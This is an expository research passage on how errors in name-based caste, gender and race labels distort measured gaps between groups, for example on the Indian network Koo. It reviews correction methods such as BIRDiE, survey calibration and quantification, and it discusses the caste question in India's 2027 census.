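Labelling errors distort comparisons between groups because each labelled group contains some members of the other. Among Koo users who stated their gender, Singh and colleagues found that 58,996 women averaged 632.9 followers and 699,083 men averaged 117.0, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. If a model had labelled these users from their names and got a random 7.5% of each gender wrong, the accounts labelled female would belong to about 54,600 women and 52,400 men, and would average 380 followers. The accounts labelled male would nearly all belong to men and would average 121. The ratio would fall to about 3.2 to 1.

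### Why random errors shrink a gap

If the people a method mislabels are typical of their true group, comparing the averages of two labelled groups gives

measured gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the fractions of wrong labels in the two groups. In the example, 49% of the female labels and 0.7% of the male labels are wrong, so the gap of 516 followers shrinks by half, to 260. Chasalow and colleagues derive a similar result for race within a single place. Giving everyone their most probable race shrinks the gap in proportion to the total misclassification rate, whichever group is ahead.

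How much labelling errors shrink the measured gap depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on the model. If there had been as many women as men, only 7.5% of the users given each label would have been mislabelled, and the gap would have shrunk by 15%. The errors therefore distort comparisons most on networks where one group is scarce, which are the networks where researchers most want to compare groups.

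Even the true ratio of 5.4 would not describe Koo as a whole. The users who stated a gender made up less than a fifth of the total but had about 120 million of the 163 million follower relationships that Singh and colleagues collected. They averaged 158 followers each, while everyone else averaged about 13.

### Koo's voice ratios

In the data used by Vahini and colleagues, users labelled as women had 21.8% of the voice on Koo (followers multiplied by posts) and 14.1% of the accounts. If the gender model mislabelled 7.5% of each gender, and the mislabelled users were typical of their actual gender, women's true shares would be 16.8% of the voice and 7.7% of the accounts. Men's total voice would then be 4.9 times women's, instead of the published 3.59. But the average woman would have 2.4 times as much voice as the average man, instead of the 1.7 implied by the published figures. The labelling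 errors would therefore make both men's lead in total voice and women's lead per account look smaller than they are.

If the caste labels have a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, one of the plausible combinations considered earlier, Reserved users would have 8.3% of the voice, close to the published 8.7%, but would hold 20% of the accounts instead of 14%. The average Reserved user would then have 35% as much voice as the average General user, while the published figures imply 58%.

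These corrections are only illustrations, since a handful of wrong labels on very popular accounts could move either ratio up or down.

The figure of 37.58 for General men against Reserved women is even less certain, because Vahini and colleagues got it by multiplying the ratios for gender and caste. Women had 21.8% of the voice and Reserved users had 8.7%, so Reserved women could have had anything from almost none to 8.7%:

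| Reserved women's share of all voice | General men's voice ÷ Reserved women's voice |
|---|---|
| 8.7% | 9 |
| 3.0% | 24 |
| 1.9% (the same share of women in both castes) | 37.6 |
| 1.0% | 70 |
| 0.5% | 140 |

The published ratios are thus compatible with any figure from about 9 upward. Vahini and colleagues had a gender label and a caste label for each account, so they could have added up the voice of the two groups directly instead of multiplying the ratios.

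### When errors exaggerate a gap

Mislabelled people often differ from the rest of their group. Suppose 1,000 General users average 100 followers. Of 1,000 Reserved users, half have a recognisable caste surname and average 60 followers, while the other half have a neutral name and average 100, perhaps because more of them live in cities. Reserved users average 80 overall, so the true gap is 20. If a method labels every neutral name General, the measured averages will be 60 for Reserved users and 100 for General users, which doubles the gap to 40.

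If we swap the two halves, so that Reserved users with caste surnames average 100 and those with neutral names average 60, the labelled Reserved group averages 100 and the labelled General group 87. Reserved users now appear to be ahead, although their true average is still 80 and that of General users is still 100.

Either pattern is possible in India. Bhupatiraju and colleagues found that neutral names were especially common among court petitioners from the Patna area, which suggests the first pattern. But they also say that keeping two surnames is most common in vulnerable communities. Nobody has compared the followers of Dalits who use caste surnames with those of Dalits who don't.

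In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out when labelling errors exaggerate a gap between groups and when they hide it. Their work responded to a dispute over American car loans. Regulators had used BISG to support a $98 million penalty against a lender, and critics said the method overstated racial gaps.

They imagine a rich neighbourhood with 70 people from an advantaged group A and 30 from a disadvantaged group B, and a poor neighbourhood with the numbers reversed. An auditor who knows only where people live labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B. In their first example, a bank lends to everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. It therefore approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 points, but the auditor finds a gap of 100 points. In the second, the bank slightly favours B within each neighbourhood.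 The true gap is 10 points, but the auditor finds 46.

Chen and colleagues propose a weighted estimate instead, in which each resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B. The table adds this estimate to their two examples, along with a third policy that favours A. The approval rates are in per cent and the gaps in percentage points:

| Bank's policy | A, rich | B, rich | A, poor | B, poor | True gap | Gap from labels | Weighted gap |
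|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B | 70 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 36 | 48 | 19 |

The weighted estimate is exact when people in the same neighbourhood are equally likely to get a loan, regardless of group. It is too high if members of B are more likely to get a loan than their neighbours from A, and too low if they are less likely. When the estimate uses names instead of neighbourhoods, the comparison is between people from different groups who share a name.

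Labels are harder to reason about, because two effects combine. One is the difference between the groups among people with the same label, and the other is the difference within each group between people whom the method recognises and people whom it misses. Applied to caste and followers, Chen and colleagues' result is that labels exaggerate General users' lead if all of these conditions hold, at least one of them strictly:

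- Recognised General users have at least as many followers as other General users.
- Recognised Reserved users have no more followers than other Reserved users.
- Among people labelled General, the Reserved ones have at least as many followers as the General ones.
- Among people labelled Reserved, the General ones have no more followers than the Reserved ones.

If every condition is reversed, labels understate the lead. In mixed cases, whether they overstate or understate it depends on how large each difference is and how many people it affects.

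Chen and colleagues used about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded the applicant's race, and inferred race again from the census tract alone. Labels overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, because the method mainly recognised Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group was a large majority, and these applicants had lower approval rates than those who lived elsewhere. The weighted estimate understated the gaps, because in most tracts White applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

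Lowering the cut-off for assigning a label reduced the exaggeration, but Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a solution. The error shrank because two opposite biases happened to offset each other in these data.

### A test where labels hid most of the gap

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, got the opposite result for labels. They compared several name-based tools on 19,998 North Carolina voters whose self-reported race and party registration are on record. In the sample, 20.4% of White voters and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points. Labels from every tool understated this gap, by 36% to 65%. Weighting by probabilities understated it more, by 58% to 81%.

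The likely reason is that party registration differs from loan approval in how it relates to the clues used for labelling. Among voters of the same race in the same county, Pipal and colleagues found no link between party and how typically Black a surname was. Black voters whom the tools mistook for White were therefore about as Democratic as other Black voters, and counting them as White made the two groups look more alike. The weighted estimate failed because it is accurate only if Black and White voters with the same name and address vote alike, which they do not.

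Labelling errors could hide or exaggerate caste gaps in follower counts on an Indian network. If caste affects a user's audience mainly through family money, schooling and contacts, a Dalit called Kumar may be as disadvantaged as one called Paswan, and errors will hide part of the gap. If other users react to the name itself, Kumar may escape much of the disadvantage, and the labels will exaggerate the gap between castes.

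Leaving people unlabelled can also distort a comparison. White voters in Pipal and colleagues' sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only about half of the voters whose race was one of the four it could choose from, and the age gap calculated from its labels was 6.0 years too large. Of that error, 4.4 years came from which voters it labelled, so the gap would have been about twice its true size even if every label had been correct. The Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" had an average age of 55, compared with 50 for all Black voters, so those it did label were younger than average.

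On Koo, 57% of accounts had no "valid" name. If Reserved users who wrote their names in Indian scripts had fewer followers than those who used Latin letters, leaving them out would make Reserved users appear to have more followers than they did, however accurately the remaining names were labelled.

### Regressions

Researchers often use regression to test whether a gap remains between people who are alike in other ways, such as age. When group labels are inferred, each group's coefficient mixes the true effects of everyone given that label. Xin and colleagues demonstrated this with 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group, gender and ZIP code, then compared premiums by self-reported race and by race inferred from names and ZIP codes.

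Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than White voters' when race was self-reported. 74% of the people labelled Black were Black and 22% were White, while 86% of those labelled White were White and 11% were Black. If everyone paid the average for their true race, the people labelled Black would pay $2.08 more than the average White voter and the people labelled White would pay $0.37 more, so the gap between the labelled groups would be $1.71.

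When Xin and colleagues ran the regression on the labels, however, the gap was $3.42. The other groups' premiums, also compared with White voters', did not follow one pattern:

| Group | Self-reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

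Mixing shrank every gap, but the errors were also related to the premiums. The method tends to give residents the race that predominates in their ZIP code, so a White person in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labelled Black, and a Black person in a mostly White area is more likely to be labelled White. Insurers also price by area, so comparing the labelled groups partly compares places, as in Chen and colleagues' example of the two neighbourhoods.

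The problem remained after Xin and colleagues controlled for age, gender and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment. The Black–White gap was $1.74 by self-reported race and $2.27 by inferred race. For Asian voters, both figures were $1.18.

Because the premiums in this test vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, the test is unusually sensitive to errors that depend on place. A caste model that uses only names is less exposed to such errors. But if a researcher adds the user's state or district to improve accuracy, the labels will also depend on place, as incomes, languages and audiences do.

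A method with high accuracy can still distort comparisons between groups. Xin and colleagues report 73.9% accuracy for Black voters, but that figure is the share of voters labelled Black who were Black. The method labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black.

### Audits of what users see

An auditor may want to know whether a network's software shows job advertisements to fewer Dalits than others. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) studies an American version of this problem. The auditor builds an audience that is half Black and half White, and runs two advertisements to it at the same time. If the software shows one advertisement to a smaller fraction of Black people than the other, the difference can't be due to who was online or what advertisers were paying, because those affected both advertisements equally.

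In most US states, an auditor testing whether advertising software discriminates by race has to infer people's race to build the audience. Imana and colleagues proved that labelling errors cannot create a false difference on average if the software treats the two test advertisements alike. If the software discriminates by true race, the errors always make the difference look smaller.

One paper measured the error rates of BISG on 100,000 North Carolina voters. With a 50% cut-off, 47% of the people labelled Black were White, and 14% of those labelled White were Black. In a hypothetical audience of 10,000, a neutral advertisement reaches 6.5% of each race, and a job advertisement reaches 20% fewer Black people and 20% more White people than the neutral one. With correct labels, 40% of the people who saw the job advertisement would be Black, 10 points below the share for the neutral advertisement.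 With inferred labels, the figure would be about 46.7%. A difference of 3.3 points could easily be chance in so small a sample, so an auditor would find no evidence of discrimination.

In Imana and colleagues' simulations with this audience size, inferred labels hid discrimination in which Black people received roughly 8% to 26% fewer showings. Larger audiences made the discrimination easier to detect but did not remove the underestimate. The simulations used real error rates but did not test advertisements on a live network.

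Their proof assumes that the software responds to users' true race. They consider this reasonable for Meta, whose delivery system uses detailed records of behaviour that reflect race better than a name does. The assumption wouldn't hold for software that responded to names, which would treat as Black largely the same people the auditor had labelled Black. For caste, an audit based on names would be most sensitive to discrimination against recognisable names, and could miss discrimination based on whom users know or what they read.

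### Rankings adjusted with wrong labels

A network can also use inferred labels to change what it shows. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested an algorithm that LinkedIn had used in its search tool for finding job candidates. The algorithm reorders a list so that each group's share near the top matches its share of all candidates. They applied it to lists of chess players, startup founders and show jumpers, taking gender from people's profiles and paying workers to judge race from photographs. Then they replaced these labels with ones software inferred from names or faces.

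For the chess players, every version with inferred labels was much less fair than the version with the original labels, and one was less fair than the unadjusted ranking. In that version, the software had labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic men. The algorithm counted them towards the Hispanic men's share of the top places, and actual Hispanic men were less represented than before the adjustment.

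Among the founders, one tool's errors left Black men overrepresented. It labelled three high-ranking Black men as White or Asian, so the algorithm counted too few Black men near the top and moved two low-ranking ones up a long way to compensate. These groups were small, so a few errors had large effects, and the workers' judgements of race were uncertain. But the mechanism would be the same for caste. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, about 28% of the Koo accounts labelled Reserved would belong to General users. If the network set aside places for Reserved users and filled them at random from the accounts with that label, General users would get about 28% of those places.

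### Reserved women and other combined groups

Labelling errors distort comparisons most for groups defined by two labels, such as Reserved women. An error in either label can put an account in the group by mistake, and the groups these accounts come from are much larger. In an extreme case among the founders Ghosh and colleagues studied, all five people whom the software labelled Hispanic men were White or Asian men.

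On Koo, 1.56% of labelled accounts, or about 27,500, carried the labels "Reserved" and "female". Suppose that the caste labels had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% for both genders, and that errors in caste and gender were independent. The published shares then imply who owned these accounts, for two of the accuracies that Vahini and colleagues report for gender:

| True group of accounts labelled as Reserved women's | Gender accuracy 92.5% | Gender accuracy 97.1% |
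|---|---|---|
| Reserved women | 13% | 43% |
| General women | 22% | 33% |
| Reserved men | 48% | 18% |
| General men | 17% | 6% |

In both cases, most of the accounts belonged to someone else. The true share of Reserved women among all labelled accounts would be 0.4% in the first case and 1.4% in the second. A difference of less than five percentage points in gender accuracy therefore more than triples the share. If caste is harder to infer for women because so many are called Kumari or Devi, the true share would be higher in both cases.

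Comparisons of audience size are even less certain for this group. Vahini and colleagues labelled 1.56% of all accounts as Reserved women's, but 2.47% of the 1% of accounts with the most followers. The share labelled as Reserved men's fell from 12.66% to 9.00%. If the labels are right, Reserved women were unusually successful at attracting followers and Reserved men were not. But women who stated their gender had far more followers than men, and most women on Koo were probably General, so some General women wrongly labelled Reserved could explain the result. A single mislabelled account with a million followers would raise the average for accounts labelled as Reserved women's by 36 followers, and the average for those labelled as General men's by less than one.

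## Which corrections work, and what do they need?

Nobody can tell from names alone how often a model mislabels a network's users. Every correction needs the true caste of some users or an assumption about how names relate to caste, and most need both. For Indian social networks, data on users' true caste is scarce, and the usual assumptions are riskier for caste than for race.

### Asking a sample of users

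The most direct remedy is to ask some users their caste and compare their answers with the model's labels. The comparison gives the sensitivity and specificity that Rogan and Gladen's correction requires. Suppose a researcher finds 500 Reserved and 500 General users, and the model labels 72% of each group correctly. If 30% of a large network's users are Reserved, the model labels 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.28 = 41.2% of all users Reserved, and the correction brings this back to 30%.

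But the two 72% figures are themselves estimates. With 500 people in a group, each has a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500) = 2.0 percentage points. The correction divides by 0.72 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.44, which magnifies that error. The standard error of the corrected share is

√(0.3² + 0.7²) × 2.0 / 0.44 = 3.5 points

so the 95% margin is about ±7 points, and the researcher can say only that the Reserved share is probably between 23% and 37%. Labelling millions more users would not narrow this range, because all of the uncertainty comes from the error rates. Halving it would take 2,000 people in each group. If 30% of users are Reserved and one in ten replies, finding 500 Reserved respondents means contacting about 17,000 users, and finding 2,000 means contacting about 67,000.

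If everyone answered, a random sample of 1,000 users would give a better estimate of the Reserved share without any model, with a margin of only ±2.8 points. But measuring the model's error rates doesn't require the two groups to be equally willing to answer. If 60% of General users reply but only 40% of Reserved users do, Reserved users make up 22% of the replies, though they are 30% of users. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, as long as the people who reply have names as recognisable as those of the rest of their group.

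Some groups are probably less willing than others to reveal their caste in a survey. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, by Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, cites a field study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and African-American patients were less comfortable than White ones. Dalits who use a neutral name to hide their caste may be the least willing to reveal it in a survey. If their absence from the survey raised the measured sensitivity from 72% to 80%, the corrected share would drop from 30% to 25%.

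India has records that pair names with caste, such as engineering exam results, Bihar's land records and lists of Rajasthan's village heads. But error rates measured on exam candidates could not explain the Reserved share on Koo, so a network needs a sample of its own users. The Koo users who had stated their gender were a large enough sample to make sampling error negligible, and the only doubt would have been whether their names were typical.

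Before paying for a survey, a researcher can cheaply check whether the task is feasible by having several language models label the same people and measuring how often they agree. Dasanaike did this with three models. Pairs of models agreed on race for 86% of Florida voters, and the models' average accuracy was 75%. On caste category, they agreed for only 47% of people in Bihar, where average accuracy was 58%, and 31% in Rajasthan, where it was 35%. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because models can make the same mistake. If they all label every Kumar as General, they will agree even on the Kumars who belong to other categories.

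### Combining answers with labels

If a researcher can draw users at random and nearly all of them answer, labels for the whole network can make the survey more precise. Prediction-powered inference, a recent family of methods, estimates a group's share as

share stated in sample + w × (share labelled in network − share labelled in sample)

Suppose 30.5% of the sample say they are Reserved, while the model labels 41.5% of the sample and 41.2% of the network Reserved. The sample seems to contain slightly too many people with Reserved-sounding names. With w = 1, the estimate is 30.5 − (41.5 − 41.2) = 30.2%. The model can be badly wrong without biasing this result, because its errors affect the network and the sample equally.

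The gain in precision depends on how accurate the labels are. With 1,000 respondents and a model that is 72% accurate, setting w to 1 widens the margin of error from ±2.8 to ±3.2 points. The best value of w is about 0.38, which narrows the margin to ±2.6 points, the same improvement as adding about 200 respondents. Gender labels help much more. If 10% of users are women and the model labels 97% of each gender correctly, the margin shrinks from ±1.9 to ±1.0 points, as if the researcher had surveyed 3,700 people instead of 1,000.

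Design-based supervised learning extends this idea to samples in which some users have a higher chance of selection than others. The researcher sets each user's chance in advance, and then gives every user whom they ask the value

label + (answer − label) / chance of selection

where 1 means Reserved and 0 means General. Users whom they do not ask keep their label. Take a woman whom the model labels General and who had a 1 in 50 chance of selection. If she says she is Reserved, her value is 0 + 1 / 0.02 = 50, because she stands for others like her whom nobody asked. The values make no sense for individuals, but their average over all users is an unbiased estimate of the Reserved share, however bad the labels are.

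This would suit a measure like Koo's voice, which depends heavily on a few popular accounts. A researcher could ask the owners of all the most-followed accounts and one in a thousand of the rest to state their caste, multiply each user's value by their voice, and add up the results. The total would then use celebrities' stated castes, so a wrong guess from a celebrity's name couldn't distort it.

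Both methods replace assumptions about the model with the assumption that people who answer the survey are like those who do not. If a researcher invites users at random and one in ten answers, only the choice of whom to invite was random.

### Estimating shares directly

Quantification methods estimate a group's share without trying to classify each person correctly. They still need some people whose group the researcher knows. The simplest, "adjusted classify and count", is the Rogan–Gladen correction under another name. A variant applies the same adjustment to summed probabilities. A method called SLD instead recalculates everyone's probabilities with each new estimate of the share until the estimate stops changing, as in the earlier example where the estimated SC share fell from 17.4% to 5%.

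Fabris and colleagues tested these methods on gaps. They trained a program to predict, for example, who had a high income, then estimated how much more often it gave a favourable prediction to one group than to the other. In one set of tests, they greatly changed the mix of groups between the people with known group membership and the people under study. The average error of the estimated gap, in percentage points, was:

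| Method | Sex, US income survey | Race, Florida defendants | Sex, Taiwanese credit card customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 38.2 | 54.1 | 34.5 |
| Averaged probabilities | 29.9 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| Adjusted classify and count | 10.3 | 49.5 | 34.1 |
| Adjusted probabilities | 6.1 | 25.2 | 25.9 |
| SLD | 5.5 | 16.9 | 19.0 |

SLD had the smallest error in all three datasets, but the error was small enough to be useful only in the income survey. Sex was easier to infer in that survey than group membership was in the other two datasets, so those two are better guides to what to expect for caste, although none of the tests used names.

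When the mix stayed the same and only the number of people with known membership varied, from 1,000 upward, averaged probabilities were off by 1 to 3 points. Adjusted classify and count was off by 8 points in the income survey and by 38 and 34 points in the others, because it divides by a small number that a small sample cannot estimate precisely. SLD was off by 3 to 14 points. With only a thousand respondents, SLD is therefore a better choice than adjusted classify and count, but averaged probabilities are better still if there is good reason to think the mix hasn't changed.

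Fabris and colleagues calculate a gap by estimating the group's share separately among people with a good outcome and among everyone else. Suppose Reserved users are 10% of a network's 1,000 most-followed users and 22% of the other 9,000. Then 100 of the 2,080 Reserved users (4.8%) are in the most-followed group, compared with 900 of the 7,920 General users (11.4%).

They also train a separate estimator for each set of people, which could matter a great deal for caste. If Dalits with neutral names attract more followers than those with caste surnames, a model will miss a larger share of popular Dalits than of other Dalits. Separate estimators allow for this difference. SLD and the adjusted probabilities did considerably worse with a single estimator, sometimes worse than classify and count. But each estimator needs its own respondents, and a network may have few popular Dalits to ask.

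All the adjustments in the table, like the Rogan–Gladen correction, would have failed for Koo if they had relied on the exam candidates, because they account for a change in the mix of groups but not in the names within each group.

### Gaps between castes

Without any stated castes from the network, researchers have to make assumptions about people who share a name. Consider an invented network of 1,000 users with only two surnames. All 100 Paswans are SC, and so are 100 of the 900 Kumars, but the researcher does not know which ones. Ten Paswans and 180 Kumars have a verified badge. The gap between SC users and others depends on how many SC Kumars have one:

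| Assumption about SC Kumars | SC Kumars with a badge | All SC users with a badge | Others with a badge | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None has a badge | 0 | 5% | 22.5% | −17.5 |
| As likely as Paswans | 10 | 10% | 21.25% | −11.25 |
| As likely as other Kumars | 20 | 15% | 20% | −5 |
| All have a badge | 100 | 55% | 10% | +45 |

Weighting by probability gives −5 because it counts every Kumar as one-ninth SC, whether or not they have a badge. The probabilities here are already perfectly calibrated, so better calibration would not help.

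Calibration is still worth checking for each group. Kozlowski and colleagues had two coders look up 300 scientific authors online and judge their race from photographs and biographies. Labels of Asian authors were mostly right at every probability from 70% up, but at 70–79%, many labels of Black authors were wrong or uncertain. To check caste labels, a researcher would have to ask users their caste.

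Kallus, Mao and Zhou proved in 2022 that data on names generally cannot determine such a gap, and showed how to calculate the full range of gaps that fit the data. In the example, the range runs from −17.5 to +45 points, so the researcher can't tell which group is ahead. Under the mild assumption that SC Kumars are no more likely than other Kumars to have a badge, the range narrows to between −17.5 and −5 points, so SC users must be behind.

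Fabris and colleagues point out that these bounds require the data linking names to groups and the data linking names to outcomes to describe the same population. A researcher in India could link names to groups with *outkast*'s census counts and names to outcomes with the network's own data. But if Dalits on the network have a different mix of surnames from Dalits in general, the true gap may lie outside the bounds.

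### BIRDiE

McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, proposed a method called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which uses surnames differently. It assumes that among people of the same race who live in the same place, surname has no relation to the outcome. In the example, this means that SC Kumars are as likely as Paswans to have a badge, as in the second row of the table. If a is the badge rate for SC users and b is the rate for others, each surname supplies an equation:

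Paswan: a = 0.10
Kumar: (1/9)a + (8/9)b = 0.20

The solution is a = 10% and b = 21.25%, a gap of −11.25 points. Real data have thousands of surnames but only a few groups, so there are many more equations than unknowns. BIRDiE finds the rates that best fit all the equations and keeps every rate between 0 and 100%, which simple least squares would not.

In North Carolina, where voters state their race, the true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. Weighting by BISG probabilities gave an estimate of 24.1 points. BIRDiE used the same probabilities and gave an estimate of 48.5 points, removing about 80% of the weighting error.

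Name-based discrimination would violate BIRDiE's assumption. Suppose other users shun people called Paswan but treat every Kumar alike because they cannot tell who is SC. SC Kumars then get badges as often as other Kumars, and the true gap is −5 points. BIRDiE would still estimate it at −11.25, because it assumes SC Kumars fare as badly as Paswans. Weighting would give the correct figure of −5. McCartan and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a manager who reads job applications on paper. If the manager never sees an applicant's race and reacts only to names and addresses, weighting works, provided the probabilities use everything the manager sees.

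Caste in India may well affect people both through their names, as in Thorat and Attewell's experiment with job applications, and through their families' money and contacts. If so, the badge rate for SC Kumars probably lies between the rates for Paswans and other Kumars, which would put the true gap between the two estimates. Reporting both estimates would be more honest than choosing one.

McCartan and colleagues warn that the assumption can also fail for a reason unrelated to discrimination, when a category is too broad. Their example is Asian Americans, whose surnames often indicate a country of origin that is related to income. Indian caste categories are much broader. The Reserved category covers both Yadavs and Paswans, so surnames within it are related to almost any outcome that depends on wealth. BIRDiE would be safer for comparing SC users with everyone else, although SC jatis also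 differ from one another. This is also the comparison that *outkast*'s counts allow.

### Whether language-model labels help

A language model that made fewer errors, or errors less related to the outcome, would leave less to correct. Dasanaike tested this on voters in Florida and North Carolina. He estimated gaps between White voters and Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, and compared them with the gaps by self-reported race. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

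| Method | Votes frequently | Lives in a higher-income area | Registered Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BISG alone | 4.1 | 7.2 | 22.7 |
| BISG with BIRDiE | 3.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini's labels | 1.9 | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| Classifier trained on Gemini's labels, with BIRDiE | 7.4 | 6.2 | 4.2 |

Language-model labels reduced the bias, and worked best for voting and neighbourhood income, which vary by place. BISG misclassifies Black voters as White more often in richer areas. Gemini's labels roughly halved the link between this error and neighbourhood income in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, but not in Florida. For party registration, Gemini's labels still left more than 10 points of error, and BIRDiE did better.

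BIRDiE mostly overstated the gaps in the first two columns. Dasanaike ran it without including place in the part of the model that predicts the outcome, although McCartan and colleagues recommend including it. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests a different remedy when place affects the outcome. It infers race from surnames alone, which makes the estimate less precise. Follower counts on an Indian network depend on language and region, so any use of BIRDiE there would have to deal with the effect of place.

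Good calibration did not ensure accurate estimates of gaps. The probabilities from Dasanaike's classifier were off by only about 3 points in Florida, but when he weighted voters by them, the estimated gaps were off by 6.6 points on average for the first two outcomes and by 24.5 for party. The uncertainty intervals he calculated from those probabilities contained the true gap in five of twelve cases for the first two outcomes and in none of six for party. Such intervals reflect uncertainty about individual voters' race but not the classifier's systematic errors, so a narrow interval can be very misleading.

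These results may not carry over to caste. Gemini labelled about 84% of the American voters correctly, even though the samples had equal numbers from each racial group. It was less accurate for caste, especially in Rajasthan, and Dasanaike did not test any gap between castes.

### Accounts without usable names

Correcting the labels doesn't help with accounts that have no label. Xin and colleagues note that dropping people with missing names can change the makeup of the sample. The standard remedy is to give more weight to labelled users who resemble the unlabelled ones in observable ways, such as language or joining date.

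For example, a network might have 600 Hindi accounts, 200 of them with usable names, and 400 English accounts, 300 of them with usable names. If the labels are right and 25% of the labelled Hindi users and 10% of the labelled English users are Reserved, the share among labelled accounts is 80 / 500 = 16%. Weighting each language by its share of all accounts gives 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 10% = 19%.

This weighting works only if labelled and unlabelled users of the same language have the same caste makeup. Suppose the unlabelled Hindi users mostly write their names in Devanagari, the Hindi script, and 40% of them are Reserved. The true share is then 25%, and weighting removes only a third of the error. Koo's data would have allowed this kind of weighting, because Singh and colleagues recorded each account's language and joining date.

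It is better to have fewer missing names in the first place. Software can convert Indian scripts into Latin letters, and MuRIL, the model that Vahini and colleagues used, was already trained on text in both. Researchers can also read a random sample of unlabelled accounts to see what fraction belong to people rather than shops or temples. A sample of 400 accounts would be enough to estimate that fraction to within 5 percentage points. Researchers would still have to ask the people in the sample to learn their caste.

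### What a study should report

A study that estimates caste or gender representation from names should report at least:

- how it defines each group, including whether it uses the central or a state OBC list, and the population with which it compares the users
- how many accounts it collected, how many of those belonged to people, and how many received a label, for each language
- a confusion matrix that counts people rather than distinct names, based on users of the same network, with the number of users asked and the number who answered
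- each group's share before and after correction, with a margin that includes the uncertainty in the error rates, or, if nobody has measured those rates, the corrected share for a range of plausible ones
- for any gap, the estimates from both weighting and BIRDiE, and the bounds
- for groups such as Reserved women, figures calculated from the individual accounts rather than by multiplying the ratios for caste and gender
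- for a language model, the exact version, prompt and reasoning setting

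## What do surveys and self-reported data show?

Surveys of Indian voters suggest that people from Reserved communities make up well over half of the country's Facebook and Twitter users. Lokniti, a research programme at the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies in Delhi, asks voters which networks they use and what caste they belong to. Its report, *Social Media & Political Behaviour* (2019), also put women at a little over a third of the users of both sites. Vahini and colleagues estimated from names that women and Reserved users each made up about 14% of users on Koo.

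### How big is each caste category?

The 2011 census counted 16.6% of Indians as SC and 8.6% as ST, but it did not count OBCs. The Mandal Commission, whose 1980 report led to the OBC quota in central government jobs, estimated them at 52% of the population by projecting from the 1931 census.

Surveys that ask people directly find fewer. After the 2024 general election, Lokniti asked 19,663 people whether they were SC, ST, OBC or General. Lokniti-CSDS's *Social and Political Barometer Posttpoll Study 2024* (2024) gives the answers:

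| Stated category | Share |
|---|---|
| SC | 16.9% |
| ST | 8.1% |
| OBC | 39.2% |
| General | 26.8% |
| Other | 3.2% |
| Don't know | 5.7% |

Even if everyone in the last two rows were OBC, the OBC share would be only 48%. The figures may differ partly because the commission classified whole communities as backward, while the survey recorded what individuals called themselves. Among people who named one of the four categories, 71% were Reserved.

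The General category is also larger than the upper castes. Lokniti puts upper castes at 20–22% of the population and counts Muslims separately, though many Muslims belong to the General category.

Asking for a jati instead of a category produced more gaps. Lokniti has no caste name for 16% of the 2024 respondents. Most of these are under a code meant for people who say they have no religion and no caste, although only 25 respondents called themselves atheists. The code list also includes some jatis twice. Dhobis, who traditionally washed clothes, are split between 28 respondents listed as OBC and 86 listed as SC, because their category depends on the state.

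### The 2027 census

The 2027 census should eventually replace these estimates, as it is the first since 1931 to ask everyone's caste. *Caste returns to census after 1931* (Kumar, 2026) reports that a cabinet committee under Prime Minister Modi decided to include caste in April 2025. The government published the 40 census questions on 14 August 2026. *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that the count was scheduled for September 2026 in Ladakh and the snow-bound parts of Jammu and Kashmir, Himachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand. The rest of the country follows in 2027.

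The census has no question about OBC status. As Sharma explains, anyone who is neither SC nor ST states a caste or sub-caste in their own words, and the census-taker writes it down. To get an OBC total, officials would have to group the different spellings, work out whether an answer like Chaudhary is a caste or just a title, and then look up each community on the central or state OBC list.

Opposition leaders objected to this format almost immediately. They asked how officials would record the answers without a prepared list for each state, Bhardwaj (2026) reports in *Is Caste Census Only In Name?*. Yadav (2026), in *जातिगत जनगणना*, a Hindi opinion article, argues for a drop-down menu instead. He writes that government commissions already have lists and codes for some 4,000 to 5,000 OBC castes and sub-castes, while the open question in the 2011 caste survey produced more than 4.6 million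 different names.

Software could group many of the spellings, but the law may not allow it. A member of an OBC panel warned that census officials have no legal authority to merge entries after recording them (Nair, 2026, *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*). The OBC Federation of India asked the Supreme Court to order a drop-down menu. On 28 October 2026 the court declined, calling it a policy matter, and told the group to take its request to the census commissioner (The New Indian Express, 2026, *SC declines plea for pre-loaded OBC caste menu in Census 2027*, where "SC" means the Supreme Court).

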